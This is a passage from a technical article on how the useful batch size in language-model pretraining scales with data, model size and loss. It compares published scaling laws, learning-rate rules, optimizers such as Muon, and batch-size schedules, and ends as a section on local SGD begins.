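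The gains were smaller for a 1-billion-parameter model that trained on 22 billion tokens. Signum needed 12% fewer steps than it did with a constant batch of 256 sequences, and sign descent without momentum needed 32% fewer. AdamW never reached the constant-batch run's loss of 2.770, ending at 2.802. Naganuma and colleagues leave open how to account for the running averages in Adam and Muon, which already remove some noise from each update.

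Developers of large models still mostly set their batch sizes by hand, according to *LIBRA*. DeepSeek-V3's batch size, for example, rose from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over 469 billion tokens.

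## How the useful batch size grows with data, model size and loss

A developer planning a run of 10 trillion tokens can afford batch-size sweeps only on runs perhaps a thousand times shorter, so the choice of batch size depends on a rule for extrapolating. The published rules are power laws:

useful batch size = constant × quantity^exponent

Researchers have modelled the useful batch size as a power of the loss the model reaches, the compute it uses or the number of tokens it trains on. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the chosen quantity allows a batch ten times as large.

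### Loss, compute or data

OpenAI's 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* measured the critical batch size on small models and fitted it as a power law in the loss those models reached. The dependence on loss follows naturally from the noise-scale theory, in which individual gradients agree less as the loss falls.

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek used compute. It looked for the optimal batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed budget, in small runs and fitted

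B_opt = 0.292 × C^0.327

where C is the run's compute in FLOP and the result is in tokens. Ten times the compute then calls for a batch about 2.1 times as large.

Zhang and colleagues used data. Their law for the 20% batch size, the one with a token overhead of 20%, is

B_20 = 22.91 × D^0.47

with both the batch and the training data, D, in tokens. For each target loss, they fitted the number of steps as a constant plus a term that shrinks in proportion to the batch size, and read B_20 off the fitted curve. The data law itself comes from a single 302-million-parameter model, trained on about 1.7 billion to 25 billion tokens.

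Bergsma and colleagues also settled on data, with one law for the optimal batch size and another for the critical batch size, at which the token overhead is 100%:

B_opt = 0.0306 × D^0.383

B_crit = 0.0471 × D^0.462

Both results are measured in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Their runs used 2 billion to 549 billion tokens, but the longest covered only one or two batch sizes. They fitted the laws to the smaller runs and checked them against the larger ones. Refitting the critical-batch law to every run raised the exponent to between 0.49 and 0.53.

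The two data laws have almost the same exponent, although the teams used different text, sequence lengths, learning-rate schedules and ways of measuring the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues' exponent is slightly higher, and their constant is 19% higher after conversion to the same threshold, so their critical batch size is about 1.4 times as large for a run of 12 billion tokens.

Bergsma and colleagues also compared their law with an older result. The 2019 paper that introduced LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, reported training the language model BERT on about 85 billion tokens, with no further speed-up when the batch grew from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens. The law predicts a B_crit of about 12 million tokens for a run of that length, which lies between those two batch sizes. But on the standard curve, that doubling should still have cut the number of steps by about 30%,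 so the match is only approximate.

### Why all three can fit

If a developer always trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has N = D/20 parameters, and its training compute is C = 6ND = 0.3D². A batch size that grows as D^0.47 therefore also grows as C^0.235, and on logarithmic axes it gives a straight line against either data or compute. The loss falls steadily as D grows, so each loss corresponds to one value of D, and the batch size can be fitted as a function of the loss too.

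The laws disagree only when developers split their compute differently between model size and data. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses the same compute as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. A compute law gives both the same batch size, while Zhang and colleagues' law gives the smaller model a batch 2.95 times as large. DeepSeek's team noticed that the best settings varied slightly between models with the same compute but different splits.

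Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the effects. In the first, they trained five models, from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 3.07 billion tokens. The largest model used 14 times the compute of the smallest and reached a loss of 3.06 instead of 3.37, but the fitted B_20 rose by only about 26%. In the second, they trained the 302-million-parameter model on 14 times as much data, which raised B_20 by a factor of about 3.5 according to their law.

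The same experiments count against the loss law. The 302-million-parameter model needed about 6.1 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.06, while the 1.2-billion-parameter model needed 3.07 billion. Under a loss law, the two runs would have the same critical batch size at that point, but under a data law the longer run's would be about 1.4 times as large. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on the same number of tokens behaved alike, whatever their size, as a data law implies.

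Bergsma and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader set of runs. When they plotted the optimal batch size against compute, or the critical batch size against loss, the points fell on separate parallel lines, one for each model size or each ratio of tokens to parameters. When they plotted both against data, the points for all model sizes fell close to one line.

This evidence conflicts with the noise-scale measurements described earlier, in which models of different sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss. If they also had about the same critical batch size at the same loss, a larger model trained on the same data could use a clearly larger batch, because it would reach a lower loss. The sweeps deserve more weight because they measure the token overhead directly, while the noise scale predicts it poorly for language models. But the sweeps cover a narrow range of losses,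 over which the critical batch sizes predicted by a loss law and a data law differ by less than a factor of two.

### Why more data allows a larger batch

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for each half of their result. For model size, they rely on earlier work on very wide networks. If the initial weights and learning rate are scaled correctly, networks beyond a certain width follow nearly the same path through training. Making the network wider then changes little at any batch size, so the critical batch size stays the same.

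To study the effect of data size, they analyze linear regression, a much simpler problem, trained with small random batches. Its final error depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio. A high ratio moves the weights further from their starting point, which helps the model learn, but leaves more noise in the result. As the data grow, the best ratio falls. Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high, so the quickest way to train at a lower ratio is to keep the learning rate at its stable maximum and enlarge the batch, which also means fewer steps.

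The exponent in this model ranges from zero to just under two thirds, depending on how quickly the less important directions in the data fade. The theory therefore supports the useful batch size growing with data, but it cannot predict the figure of 0.47, which comes from experiments.

An exponent near 0.5 means that longer runs need more steps as well as larger batches. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, a run on 100 times the data can use a batch 8.7 times as large at the same overhead, so it takes 11.5 times as many steps.

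If the limit depends on data, a developer who wants to finish training sooner also has a reason to train a smaller model on more text, because each step is quicker and the additional data allows a larger batch. In Bergsma and colleagues' large-batch runs, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 21.2 billion tokens offered a better combination of loss, compute and time than a 610-million-parameter model trained on 12.1 billion. The smaller model used 24% less compute, and its critical batch size under the data law is 30% higher.

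This advantage assumes that doubling the number of parameters doubles the time per step. If engineers could spread a larger model over more chips without losing speed, only the number of steps would matter, and large models trained on little text would finish first.

### Evidence that larger models prefer larger batches

In August 2026, researchers at OpenEuroLLM, a European project that builds open language models, reported that model size does matter. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted

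B_opt = 0.000099 × N^0.145 × D^0.460

in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They trained five models with 48 million to 983 million parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, trying batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences and five learning rates. For each model and token budget, they fitted a smooth bowl-shaped surface to the losses and took its lowest point as the optimum. This reduces the effect of random variation. In a test with four random seeds, the best batch size actually tried jumped between 32 and 64 sequences, while the smoothed estimate varied about a third as much.

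The effect of model size is statistically significant but small. With the fitted exponent of 0.145, a model 14 times as large would use a batch 1.5 times as large for the same data. Zhang and colleagues' fixed-data experiment also found a small positive effect, with an exponent of 0.087, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bergsma and colleagues' results hint at the same effect, since the critical batch size for their smallest model fell below the law's prediction on the longest runs.

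Ajroldi and colleagues tested their law on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had left out of the fit. Its predictions were off by 10% on average from the smoothed optimum, and by 22% from the best batch size tried. This accuracy is good, but it supports the model-size term only modestly, because that term raises the prediction for this model by just 29% or so compared with one of 300 million parameters.

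Differences in how teams set the learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. When Ajroldi and colleagues held the learning rate fixed and varied only the batch size, the exponent for model size rose to about 0.36. Larger models did better with lower learning rates, and when the learning rate is fixed, a developer can reduce the noise in each update only by enlarging the batch. Bergsma and colleagues used a method that automatically adjusts the learning rate to the model's width, which could remove some of the effect.

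### A law that includes both batch size and steps

The laws so far predict a batch size without predicting the loss. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposed a "three-term law" for the loss itself:

loss = E + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens and S the number of steps. E is the loss that would remain however large N, B and S became, and the other letters are fitted constants.

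For a fixed token budget D, the number of steps is D/B. Enlarging the batch then shrinks the third term, because each update contains less noise, and raises the fourth, because the run makes fewer updates. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives the batch size at which the two effects balance:

B_opt = (βb / γc)^(1/(β+γ)) × D^(γ/(β+γ))

Schaipp fitted the law to 246 runs from a 2025 study in which Houyi Li's team spent nearly a million GPU-hours and published every result. The fitted values are b = 4.9, β = 0.139, c = 4.27 and γ = 0.182, which give

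B_opt = 0.667 × D^0.566

or about 4.1 million tokens for a run of 1 trillion. Houyi Li's team had fitted 0.58 × D^0.571 directly to the best batch sizes, a result known as the Step-Law.

The optimal batch size is one example under the standard trade-off curve but larger under the three-term law, because more steps cannot shrink the law's third term. Training with too small a batch can therefore never reach a low target loss. This matches the minimum batch size that Zhou and colleagues found at a constant learning rate. Marek and colleagues' results with very small batches suggest that part of their disadvantage comes only from how developers usually set up Adam.

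Fitting the three-term law uses runs at poor batch sizes, which a direct fit to the best batch sizes discards. When Schaipp kept only two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of model and data, leaving 68 runs, the law still gave a best batch size of 0.84 × D^0.555. A direct fit to the same runs gave an exponent of 0.210.

Schaipp also estimated that batch sizes from roughly half the optimum to twice the optimum waste at most 5% of compute. For a run of 1 trillion tokens, that range is about 2 million to 8 million. The three-term law was too inaccurate for this estimate, so Schaipp fitted a separate curve of loss against batch size for each model and token budget. Schaipp then used a refitted version of the Chinchilla law to convert 5% of compute into a loss gap. The range was about as wide on runs from OpenEuroLLM. It also agrees with the earlier laws. For a run of 100 billion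 tokens, the standard curve with Zhang and colleagues' B_20 implies that training at twice Schaipp's optimum takes about 6% more tokens than training at the optimum.

Schaipp describes several flaws in the three-term law:

- It mispredicts the loss for the smallest and largest token budgets, since seven constants have to describe 246 runs.
- The fitted E is practically zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly. Language is partly unpredictable, so this cannot be right. On the OpenEuroLLM runs E is 0.264, and the model-size constants also differ greatly.
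- It is unreliable for dividing compute between model size and data. With the best batch size at every scale, the law reduces to the same form as the Chinchilla law, but its exponent for data is 0.079, compared with 0.336 when Schaipp fitted that form directly.
- It still needs the best learning rate for every run, and finding those took about 3,000 runs.

The law also cannot show whether the optimal batch size depends on model size, because its form assumes that it does not. Schaipp shows that the law reproduces Zhang and colleagues' finding that the critical batch size barely changes with model size, but this follows largely from the assumption. When Schaipp dropped the assumption and fitted each model separately, the exponent implied by the constants fell from about 0.76 for a 60-million-parameter model to about 0.50 for one with 1.07 billion. The 0.566 exponent therefore averages over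 models that seem to behave differently, although the fits for the smallest models used only 13 runs each.

### How far apart the predictions are

The table applies each law to two hypothetical runs, both with 20 tokens per parameter. The first is close to the scale of the experiments, and the second is about the size of a large commercial run.

| Law | What it predicts | 5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 500 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |
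|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Optimal batch size | 3.1 million | 63 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal batch size | 1.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Step-Law | Optimal batch size | 1.1 million | 15 million |
| Schaipp | Optimal batch size | 1.1 million | 15 million |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | Optimal batch size | 1.2 million | 19 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 20% batch size (B_crit/5) | 2.3 million | 20 million |
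| Zhang and colleagues | 20% batch size | 3.4 million | 30 million |

At 100 billion tokens, four of the five laws for the optimal batch size agree to within 20%. At 10 trillion tokens, the predictions range from 6 million to 63 million. DeepSeek's law is the outlier because it accounts for growth in model size as well as data. Its prediction of 63 million is more than twice the batch size that has a 20% overhead on Zhang and colleagues' curve, and would have an overhead of about 43% on the same curve.

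The spread among the data laws is unsurprising, because a little noise in the loss can greatly change the apparent best batch size, which makes the exponents hard to estimate. Schaipp fitted a power law to the best batch sizes in all of Houyi Li's runs and got 0.47 × D^0.584. Leaving out the largest token budget for each model changed the fit to 6.29 × D^0.468. For a run of 10 trillion tokens, the first formula gives a best batch size of 18 million and the second gives 7.6 million.

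The constant in front can also differ between training recipes. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate at each batch size. The best loss differed by at most 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 at 2 million. In Bergsma and colleagues' 12.1-billion-token sweep, the loss with a batch of 2.1 million tokens was 0.029 above its minimum. Their law predicts an overhead of almost 50% for a 2-million-token batch in a 10.4-billion-token run, which is hard to reconcile with a loss penalty of only 0.004. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is the different optimizer.

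### Batches in large training runs

*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) collects the batch sizes that developers reported for large models. The table combines some of these with the figures for Beam, and applies Zhang and colleagues' law to each run. If the batch size grew during training, the table shows the largest. The run lengths for Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V4 Pro are assumed to be the same as Kimi K2's. The overhead is the batch size divided by five times B_20.

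| Model | Tokens in the run | Batch size (tokens) | B_20 from the law | Implied token overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 million | 5.7 million | 11% |
| Gopher 280B | 0.3 trillion | 6 million | 5.7 million | 21% |
| PaLM 540B | 0.78 trillion | 4.2 million | 8.9 million | 9% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 1.4 trillion | 3 million | 12 million | 5% |
| Llama 3 405B | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 16 million | 36 million | 9% |
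| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 36 million | 37% |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 50.3 million | 44 million | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 94.4 million | 36 million | 52% |

From GPT-3 to Kimi K2, the number of tokens grew 52-fold and the batch size 21-fold. Under the law, the batch size could have grown only 6.4-fold at constant overhead. Developers of the newest models in the table seem either to accept more waste than earlier developers did or to have found ways to use large batches more efficiently. Kimi K2's developers used a version of Muon, which tolerates larger batches than Adam, so the law probably overstates their overhead.

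The overhead for DeepSeek-V4 Pro depends heavily on the assumed run length, and would be 38% with twice as many tokens. The calculation also treats each batch size as constant, which overstates the overhead for models that began training with smaller batches, such as Llama 3.

All of these overheads are extrapolated from models with at most 1.2 billion parameters, trained with Adam. The law's dependence on data comes from a single 302-million-parameter model. Kimi K2's run was about 630 times as long as the longest run used to fit the law. At that length, an error of 0.05 in the data exponent would change B_20 by about 38%, and Kimi K2's overhead could be anywhere from 27% to 51%.

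Other laws widen the range of overhead estimates. Bergsma and colleagues' formula puts B_crit for a 15.5-trillion-token run at about 120 million tokens, which implies an overhead of 56% for a 67-million-token batch and 13% for a 16-million-token batch. Zhang and colleagues' law understates the growth because their B_20 includes a constant 307 sequences from the reference batch, almost a third of the total in their shortest run but less than a tenth in their longest. Subtracting this constant raises the exponent to about 0.58 and lowers the overheads to roughly 20% and 5%.

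## Optimizers, learning-rate rules and batch schedules that raise the limit

The critical batch size depends on the training method as well as on how much data the run uses. A batch size that wastes tokens at a badly chosen learning rate may use them efficiently at a better one. Some optimizers benefit more than others from a precise gradient. A developer can also change the batch size during the run to keep it closer to the best value at each stage.

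### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

The usual guide for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the linear rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. One step on 4 million tokens then replaces four steps on 1 million tokens each.

The usual guide for Adam is the square-root rule, which doubles the learning rate when the batch size quadruples. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. At small batch sizes that typical size is mostly noise, which shrinks as the batch grows, so Adam's steps get longer even at a fixed learning rate. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 1 and the noise at a batch of 1 million tokens has a standard deviation of 10. Adam divides by √(1² + 10²), or 10.05, so the average update is 0.0995 times the learning rate. At 4 million tokens the noise is 5 and Adam divides by 5.10, so the average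 update is 0.196 times the learning rate, or 1.97 times as long. Doubling the learning rate makes it 3.94 times as long, close to the combined length of the four smaller-batch steps it replaces.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) derives the square-root rule differently, by keeping the variance of each update constant. Taken literally, that argument gives the same rule for SGD, where one step on 4 million tokens would then make only as much progress as two small steps. The argument is more useful as a reason for caution, since the square-root rule is less likely than the linear one to set the learning rate too high after a large increase in batch size.

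Both rules assume that noise limits the length of a step. Past the critical batch size, curvature limits it instead, so the best learning rate levels off while the rules keep raising it. For SGD, the best rate follows the earlier formula, η_max / (1 + B_noise/B). Tao and colleagues generalize this curve by raising the denominator to a power, about one half for Adam. The table applies both curves to a noise scale of 10 million tokens. Each rule starts from the best learning rate at a batch size of 1 million tokens, and all rates are shown as fractions of the maximum.

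| Batch size (tokens) | Best rate, SGD | Linear rule | Best rate, Adam | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 million | 29% | 36% | 53% | 60% |
| 16 million | 62% | 145% | 78% | 121% |
| 64 million | 86% | 582% | 93% | 241% |

At a batch size of 16 million tokens, the linear rule gives a learning rate 2.4 times the best one. In the quadratic model, any step more than twice the best length raises the loss. The square-root rule's error grows more slowly with batch size, but at 64 million tokens it also gives a rate 2.6 times the best one.

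Tao and colleagues saw a small error in the opposite direction. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 3.2 billion active parameters on about 2 trillion tokens with AdamW. They raised the batch size from 1 million to 25 million tokens in six jumps, scaling the learning rate by the square-root rule. After the later jumps the loss curve changed shape, as if the learning rate had become slightly too low. In their internal tuning runs, an exponent of 0.53 instead of 0.5 smoothed the jumps more consistently. Over the full 25-fold increase in batch size, the larger exponent makes the final learning rate only about 10% higher.

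One possible cause is that just after a jump, Adam's running average of squared gradients still reflects the old, noisier batches, which makes its steps too short. But in this run the average covered only about 20 steps, while the change in the loss curve lasted for thousands. Tao and colleagues recommend 0.53 for their own recipe and do not claim it applies elsewhere.

A broader set of results suggests that no single rule works everywhere. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* covers 216 rules for Muon in language modelling, each a different combination of changes to the learning rate, weight decay and running averages. The researchers tuned the settings at 128,000 tokens per batch, then applied every rule to four larger batch sizes, with 1.7 billion tokens per run. From 1 million tokens upward, the linear and square-root rules they had derived from theory both did worse than leaving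 the settings unchanged. The best rule kept the learning rate constant and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size, much as Bergsma and colleagues had recommended for AdamW. For an image classifier, however, the square-root rule gave a loss within 0.006 of that from retuning every setting.

### Warmup, LARS and LAMB

Early work on large batches mostly tried to keep high learning rates from destabilizing training. Goyal and colleagues used gradual warmup for their one-hour ImageNet run, and it is still standard. LARS, introduced in 2017 for image classifiers, instead addressed differences between layers. The ratio of weights to gradient varies widely, so a learning rate that suits one layer may be far too high for another. LARS makes the size of each layer's update proportional to the size of its weights. LAMB, from 2019, does the same with Adam's updates, and its developers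 used it to train BERT in 76 minutes.

Zachary Nado's team at Google reported in 2021 that ordinary momentum and Adam, when carefully tuned, could match LARS and LAMB at the same batch sizes. Much of the apparent advantage of LARS and LAMB may therefore have come from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

### Why better optimizers help mainly at large batches

In 2019 Guodong Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the 2024 data law) used a noisy quadratic model to explain how the choice of optimizer affects the critical batch size. The loss in this model is a bowl that curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. Each gradient is the true slope plus random noise, which shrinks as the batch grows.

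On a quadratic loss, SGD becomes unstable if its learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the steepest curvature. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, SGD with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum along the steep direction in one step, but covers only 1% of the remaining distance per step along the shallow one. Reducing that distance 100-fold takes about 460 steps. A larger batch does not help, because the steep direction limits the learning rate.

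Preconditioning divides the update in each direction by an estimate of its curvature. With exact gradients and perfect estimates, one step reaches the minimum in both directions. But the division also multiplies the noise in the shallow direction by 100, which leaves about 200 times as much loss there as SGD would at the same batch size. The developer can remove the extra noise by making the steps 100 times shorter, which brings back the 460 steps, or by using a batch 200 times as large, which keeps the single step. Preconditioning therefore greatly reduces the number of steps here, but only at large batches.

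Momentum similarly adds little when noise limits training. Momentum of 0.9 then has about the same effect as a learning rate ten times as high, which the developer could have chosen anyway because the learning rate is still far below the point of instability. When curvature is the limit, momentum lets the weights build up speed along the shallow direction, while gradients in the steep direction alternate in sign and largely cancel. In the example, this cuts the number of steps from hundreds to a few dozen.

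Real networks behave much as the model predicts. Zhang's team found much larger critical batch sizes with Adam, and with a stronger preconditioner called K-FAC, than with SGD and momentum. Marek and colleagues found plain SGD competitive with Adam at a batch of one sequence. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* proves for the quadratic model that, even when each method has its best learning rate and momentum, SGD can do better at small batches and full preconditioning at large ones.

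The model also helps explain why the learning-rate rules fail. With a simplified relative of Adam, the best learning rate for a direction grows with roughly the square root of the batch size if noise dominates, and closer to linearly if curvature does. A network has both kinds of direction, so a rule that uses one exponent for the whole network is wrong for some of them.

The ranking of optimizers can change with the batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* compared five optimizers on runs of 1.7 billion tokens, tuning each one separately at every batch size. Two of them, Shampoo and SOAP, are preconditioners that track how the rows and columns of each gradient matrix vary together. SOAP was best at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012 in loss, but at 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens and lost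 to it by 0.0037 at 2 million. These gaps are small, but papers often promote a new optimizer based on gaps of this size measured at a single batch size.

### How Muon works

Muon, introduced in 2024, is the preconditioner that developers of large models have adopted most widely. For each weight matrix it does the following:

1. It multiplies a running sum of past gradients by about 0.95 and adds the new gradient.
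2. It multiplies the new sum by 0.95 and adds the current gradient again, which gives the latest batch a little extra weight.
3. It equalizes the result. Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with its own strength, called a singular value. Muon keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to roughly 1.
4. It rescales the matrix to about the size of a typical AdamW update, adds weight decay, multiplies by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

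Computing the strengths exactly would be slow on a GPU. Muon instead divides the matrix by its overall size and applies the same polynomial five times, which turns each strength s into

3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Each round of Muon's calculation needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. Directions with strengths of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 end up at 0.77, 0.71 and 0.70, so one that was 50 times weaker than another becomes nearly as strong. Muon does not need the strengths to reach exactly 1. Embeddings and normalization layers usually still train with Adam.

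Shampoo reduces to this update if it uses statistics from the current gradient alone. Like other preconditioners, Muon amplifies weak directions, and in a small batch many of those are mostly noise. Under the quadratic model, Muon's advantage should therefore grow with the batch size.

### Muon at batches of up to 16 million tokens

Shah, Polloreno and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW at the company Essential AI. They trained models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters on web text and Python code. For the 500-million-parameter model, they used 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens on 8 to 128 Google TPU chips, and measured how long each run took to reach a target loss. Muon reached the target sooner than AdamW at every chip count tested. Overall, it needed 10–15% fewer tokens, and the saving stayed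 constant or grew as the batch grew.

Muon does more arithmetic per update than AdamW, but the amount does not depend on the batch size, so it matters less with large batches. Muon also needs less memory, because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

Shah and colleagues are skeptical of the usual way of comparing optimizers, which is to plot the number of steps against the batch size on logarithmic axes and look for the kink where perfect scaling ends. Some of their curves had no clear kink, and others had several. The slope also matters, because if the number of steps falls more slowly than the batch size grows, the run is wasting tokens even if no kink has appeared.

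Shah and colleagues tried a replacement measure, the largest batch size at which a run still needs the fewest tokens. Muon's was usually larger than AdamW's, but a little noise in the data can change this measure a lot. It also doesn't measure how token use grows at larger batch sizes. On web text, with a target loss of 3.25, both optimizers had the same value, a batch of 3.5 million tokens, but Muon's token use rose much more slowly beyond that point. Shah and colleagues therefore prefer to report the ratio of AdamW's token count to Muon's at each batch size.

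### Does Muon raise the critical batch size?

Muon could save the same share of tokens relative to AdamW at every batch size, or it could raise the critical batch size, so that the saving grows with the batch. Comparing the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's across batch sizes can distinguish these explanations. For example, suppose that both optimizers need the same number of tokens at small batches, but the critical batch size is 8 million tokens for AdamW and 16 million for Muon. On the standard trade-off curve, AdamW then needs 6% more tokens than Muon at a batch of 1 million tokens and 50% more at 16 million.

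For the 1-billion-parameter model on web text, Shah and colleagues found that the ratio rose with the batch size at high target losses but was roughly flat at lower ones, which matter more for a full training run. A saving of 10–15% is also much smaller than doubling the critical batch size would give at a batch size of 16 million tokens. Their results fit a fixed saving plus a modest rise in the critical batch size.

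Khona and colleagues, at Nvidia, report a larger effect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion total parameters, on data sets of 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. AdamW got worse beyond a certain batch size, while Muon and SOAP kept their token efficiency up to 100 million tokens per batch, though SOAP first needed changes to stop spikes in its loss. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 law, which comes from AdamW-type training, implies a token overhead of about 120% for a 3-trillion-token run at that batch size. If Muon has little overhead there, its critical batch size must be several times the one the law implies.

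There are two reasons to discount this result. Khona and colleagues set learning rates by matching update sizes across optimizers, and AdamW might have done better with separate tuning. Mixture-of-experts models also suit large batches. In their largest model each token uses 6 of 512 experts, so in a batch of 100 million tokens an average expert processes only about 1.2 million. Only the parts that every token uses, such as attention, process the full batch.

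The smaller experiments don't show the same advantage. In Naganuma and colleagues' tests on a 160-million-parameter model, raising the batch from 64 to 256 sequences increased the final loss by 0.037 with Muon and 0.024 with AdamW. But those batches are tiny, and Muon's claimed advantage is at much larger ones.

Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, derived a lower bound on the batch size at which Muon needs the least total gradient computation. The bound rises as the target gets stricter and roughly halves when momentum goes from 0.9 to 0.95. It also depends on quantities that nobody can observe directly, so it gives no number to compare with AdamW's.

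Muon most likely gives a fixed saving of around a tenth and also raises the critical batch size, though nobody has measured that increase well at scale. Even a doubling of the critical batch size would cut the estimated token overhead of Kimi K2, which used a version of Muon, from 37% to about 18%.

Pretraining loss may be the wrong measure of success, however. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. With enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW overtook those pretrained with Muon, and this happened at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters for larger models. Developers who train on hundreds of tokens per parameter have the most reason to compare the optimizers after fine-tuning.

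### Growing the batch during a run

A developer can enlarge the batch as the gradient noise scale rises. For a fixed number of tokens, training takes the fewest steps when the batch is proportional to the square root of the noise scale. In the earlier example, where the noise scale goes from 2 million to 18 million tokens, the batch would be 5 million tokens in the first half and 15 million in the second, instead of 10 million throughout. This cuts the number of steps by 10%, a modest but useful reduction.

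Merrill and colleagues tested increasing the batch size during training on OLMo 1B, using their branched-training measurements to decide when to increase it. They started at 4.2 million tokens per batch and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, raising the learning rate by a factor of √2 each time. After 608 billion tokens, they lowered the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion to imitate the end of a full run.

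| Run | Tokens per batch | Loss after 608 billion tokens | Loss after the final 50 billion | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 4.2 million | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0% |
| Growing batch | 4.2 to 16.8 million | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| Large batch | 16.8 million | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 75% |

The growing batch matched the small one, with a slightly lower loss and 43% fewer steps. It is less clear whether the growth itself was responsible, because Merrill and colleagues did not include a constant batch of about 7.4 million tokens, which would have taken the same number of steps. The constant large batch took far fewer steps and ended with a loss only 0.002 above that of the small batch. On a set of question-answering tasks, however, the small batch did best and the large batch did worst.

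Li and colleagues derived a batch schedule from the learning-rate schedule instead of the noise scale, which they treated as constant. Their formula makes the batch size at each point proportional to the current learning rate divided by the square root of the sum of the remaining learning rates. A high learning rate amplifies noise, and noise late in a run does more harm because fewer steps remain to average it out.

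If the learning rate declines linearly to zero, the best batch size is constant. Many developers now keep the learning rate flat for 90% of the run and then lower it. For that schedule, the formula starts the batch size at 53% of its average, raises it to 2.3 times the average just before the decline, and then holds it there. The formula does not depend on model size, optimizer or peak learning rate.

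With the same total tokens and number of steps, this schedule improved compute efficiency by 15% for dense Llama-style models with up to 6.6 billion parameters and by 6% for smaller mixture-of-experts models. Li and colleagues reused the learning rate and weight decay they had tuned for a constant batch, so the comparison, if anything, favors the constant batch. But the gain disappeared when they trained entirely in 16-bit precision, and their theory predicts that it shrinks as the average batch grows. Their average batches were at most about 2 million tokens, far smaller than those in large commercial runs.

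Li and colleagues also tested whether a developer can replace a falling learning rate with a growing batch. If only the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered, halving the learning rate would have the same effect as doubling the batch. They trained a 600-million-parameter model in nine pairs of runs. In each pair, one run lowered the learning rate at a constant batch size, and the other enlarged the batch at a constant learning rate, so that the ratio was identical at every step. Both runs used 2.6 billion tokens and 10,000 steps. The run with the falling learning rate had the lower loss in all nine pairs, by between 0.017 and 0.743.

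This shows that the ratio does not determine the result, at least with AdamW. It is weaker evidence against growing batches in general, because under the square-root rule for Adam, a tenfold cut in the learning rate corresponds to a hundredfold increase in the batch, and these runs increased the batch only tenfold. The largest gaps also came at the lowest learning rates, where the constant rate had to be very small to keep the token counts equal.

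### The case for small batches

Marek and colleagues question whether large batches are worth this effort. They mainly criticize gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients over several portions of text before each update. In the GPT-2 example, a single GPU could update after each of its 16 rounds instead of once at the end. This would still take about five seconds in total, because a lone GPU has no gradients to exchange. With a critical batch size of 2 million tokens, it would cut the token overhead from 26% to under 2%.

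This is a strong argument for anyone training on one or a few GPUs. Many researchers accumulate gradients only to copy the batch size of a larger run, which may waste tokens. Recipes tuned at large batches will not work unchanged, though, because Adam's running averages need the adjustment described earlier.

On thousands of chips, the small-batch approach runs into the communication limits described earlier and needs a very large number of updates. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would take 15.5 million updates at 1 million tokens per batch, compared with about 230,000 at the batch size its developers used.

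Small batches also help less on long runs, because the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. For OLMo 1B, using 4.2 million tokens per batch instead of 16.8 million lowered the final loss by only 0.002 and took four times as many steps.

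## Workers that synchronize less often

In data parallelism, every worker exchanges gradients before each weight update, which is why small batches are slow on thousands of chips. Workers can instead make many updates alone and combine the results occasionally. In the simplest version, local SGD, each worker trains its own copy of the model, and the workers periodically average their weights. Researchers have reinvented this idea several times since the 1990s.

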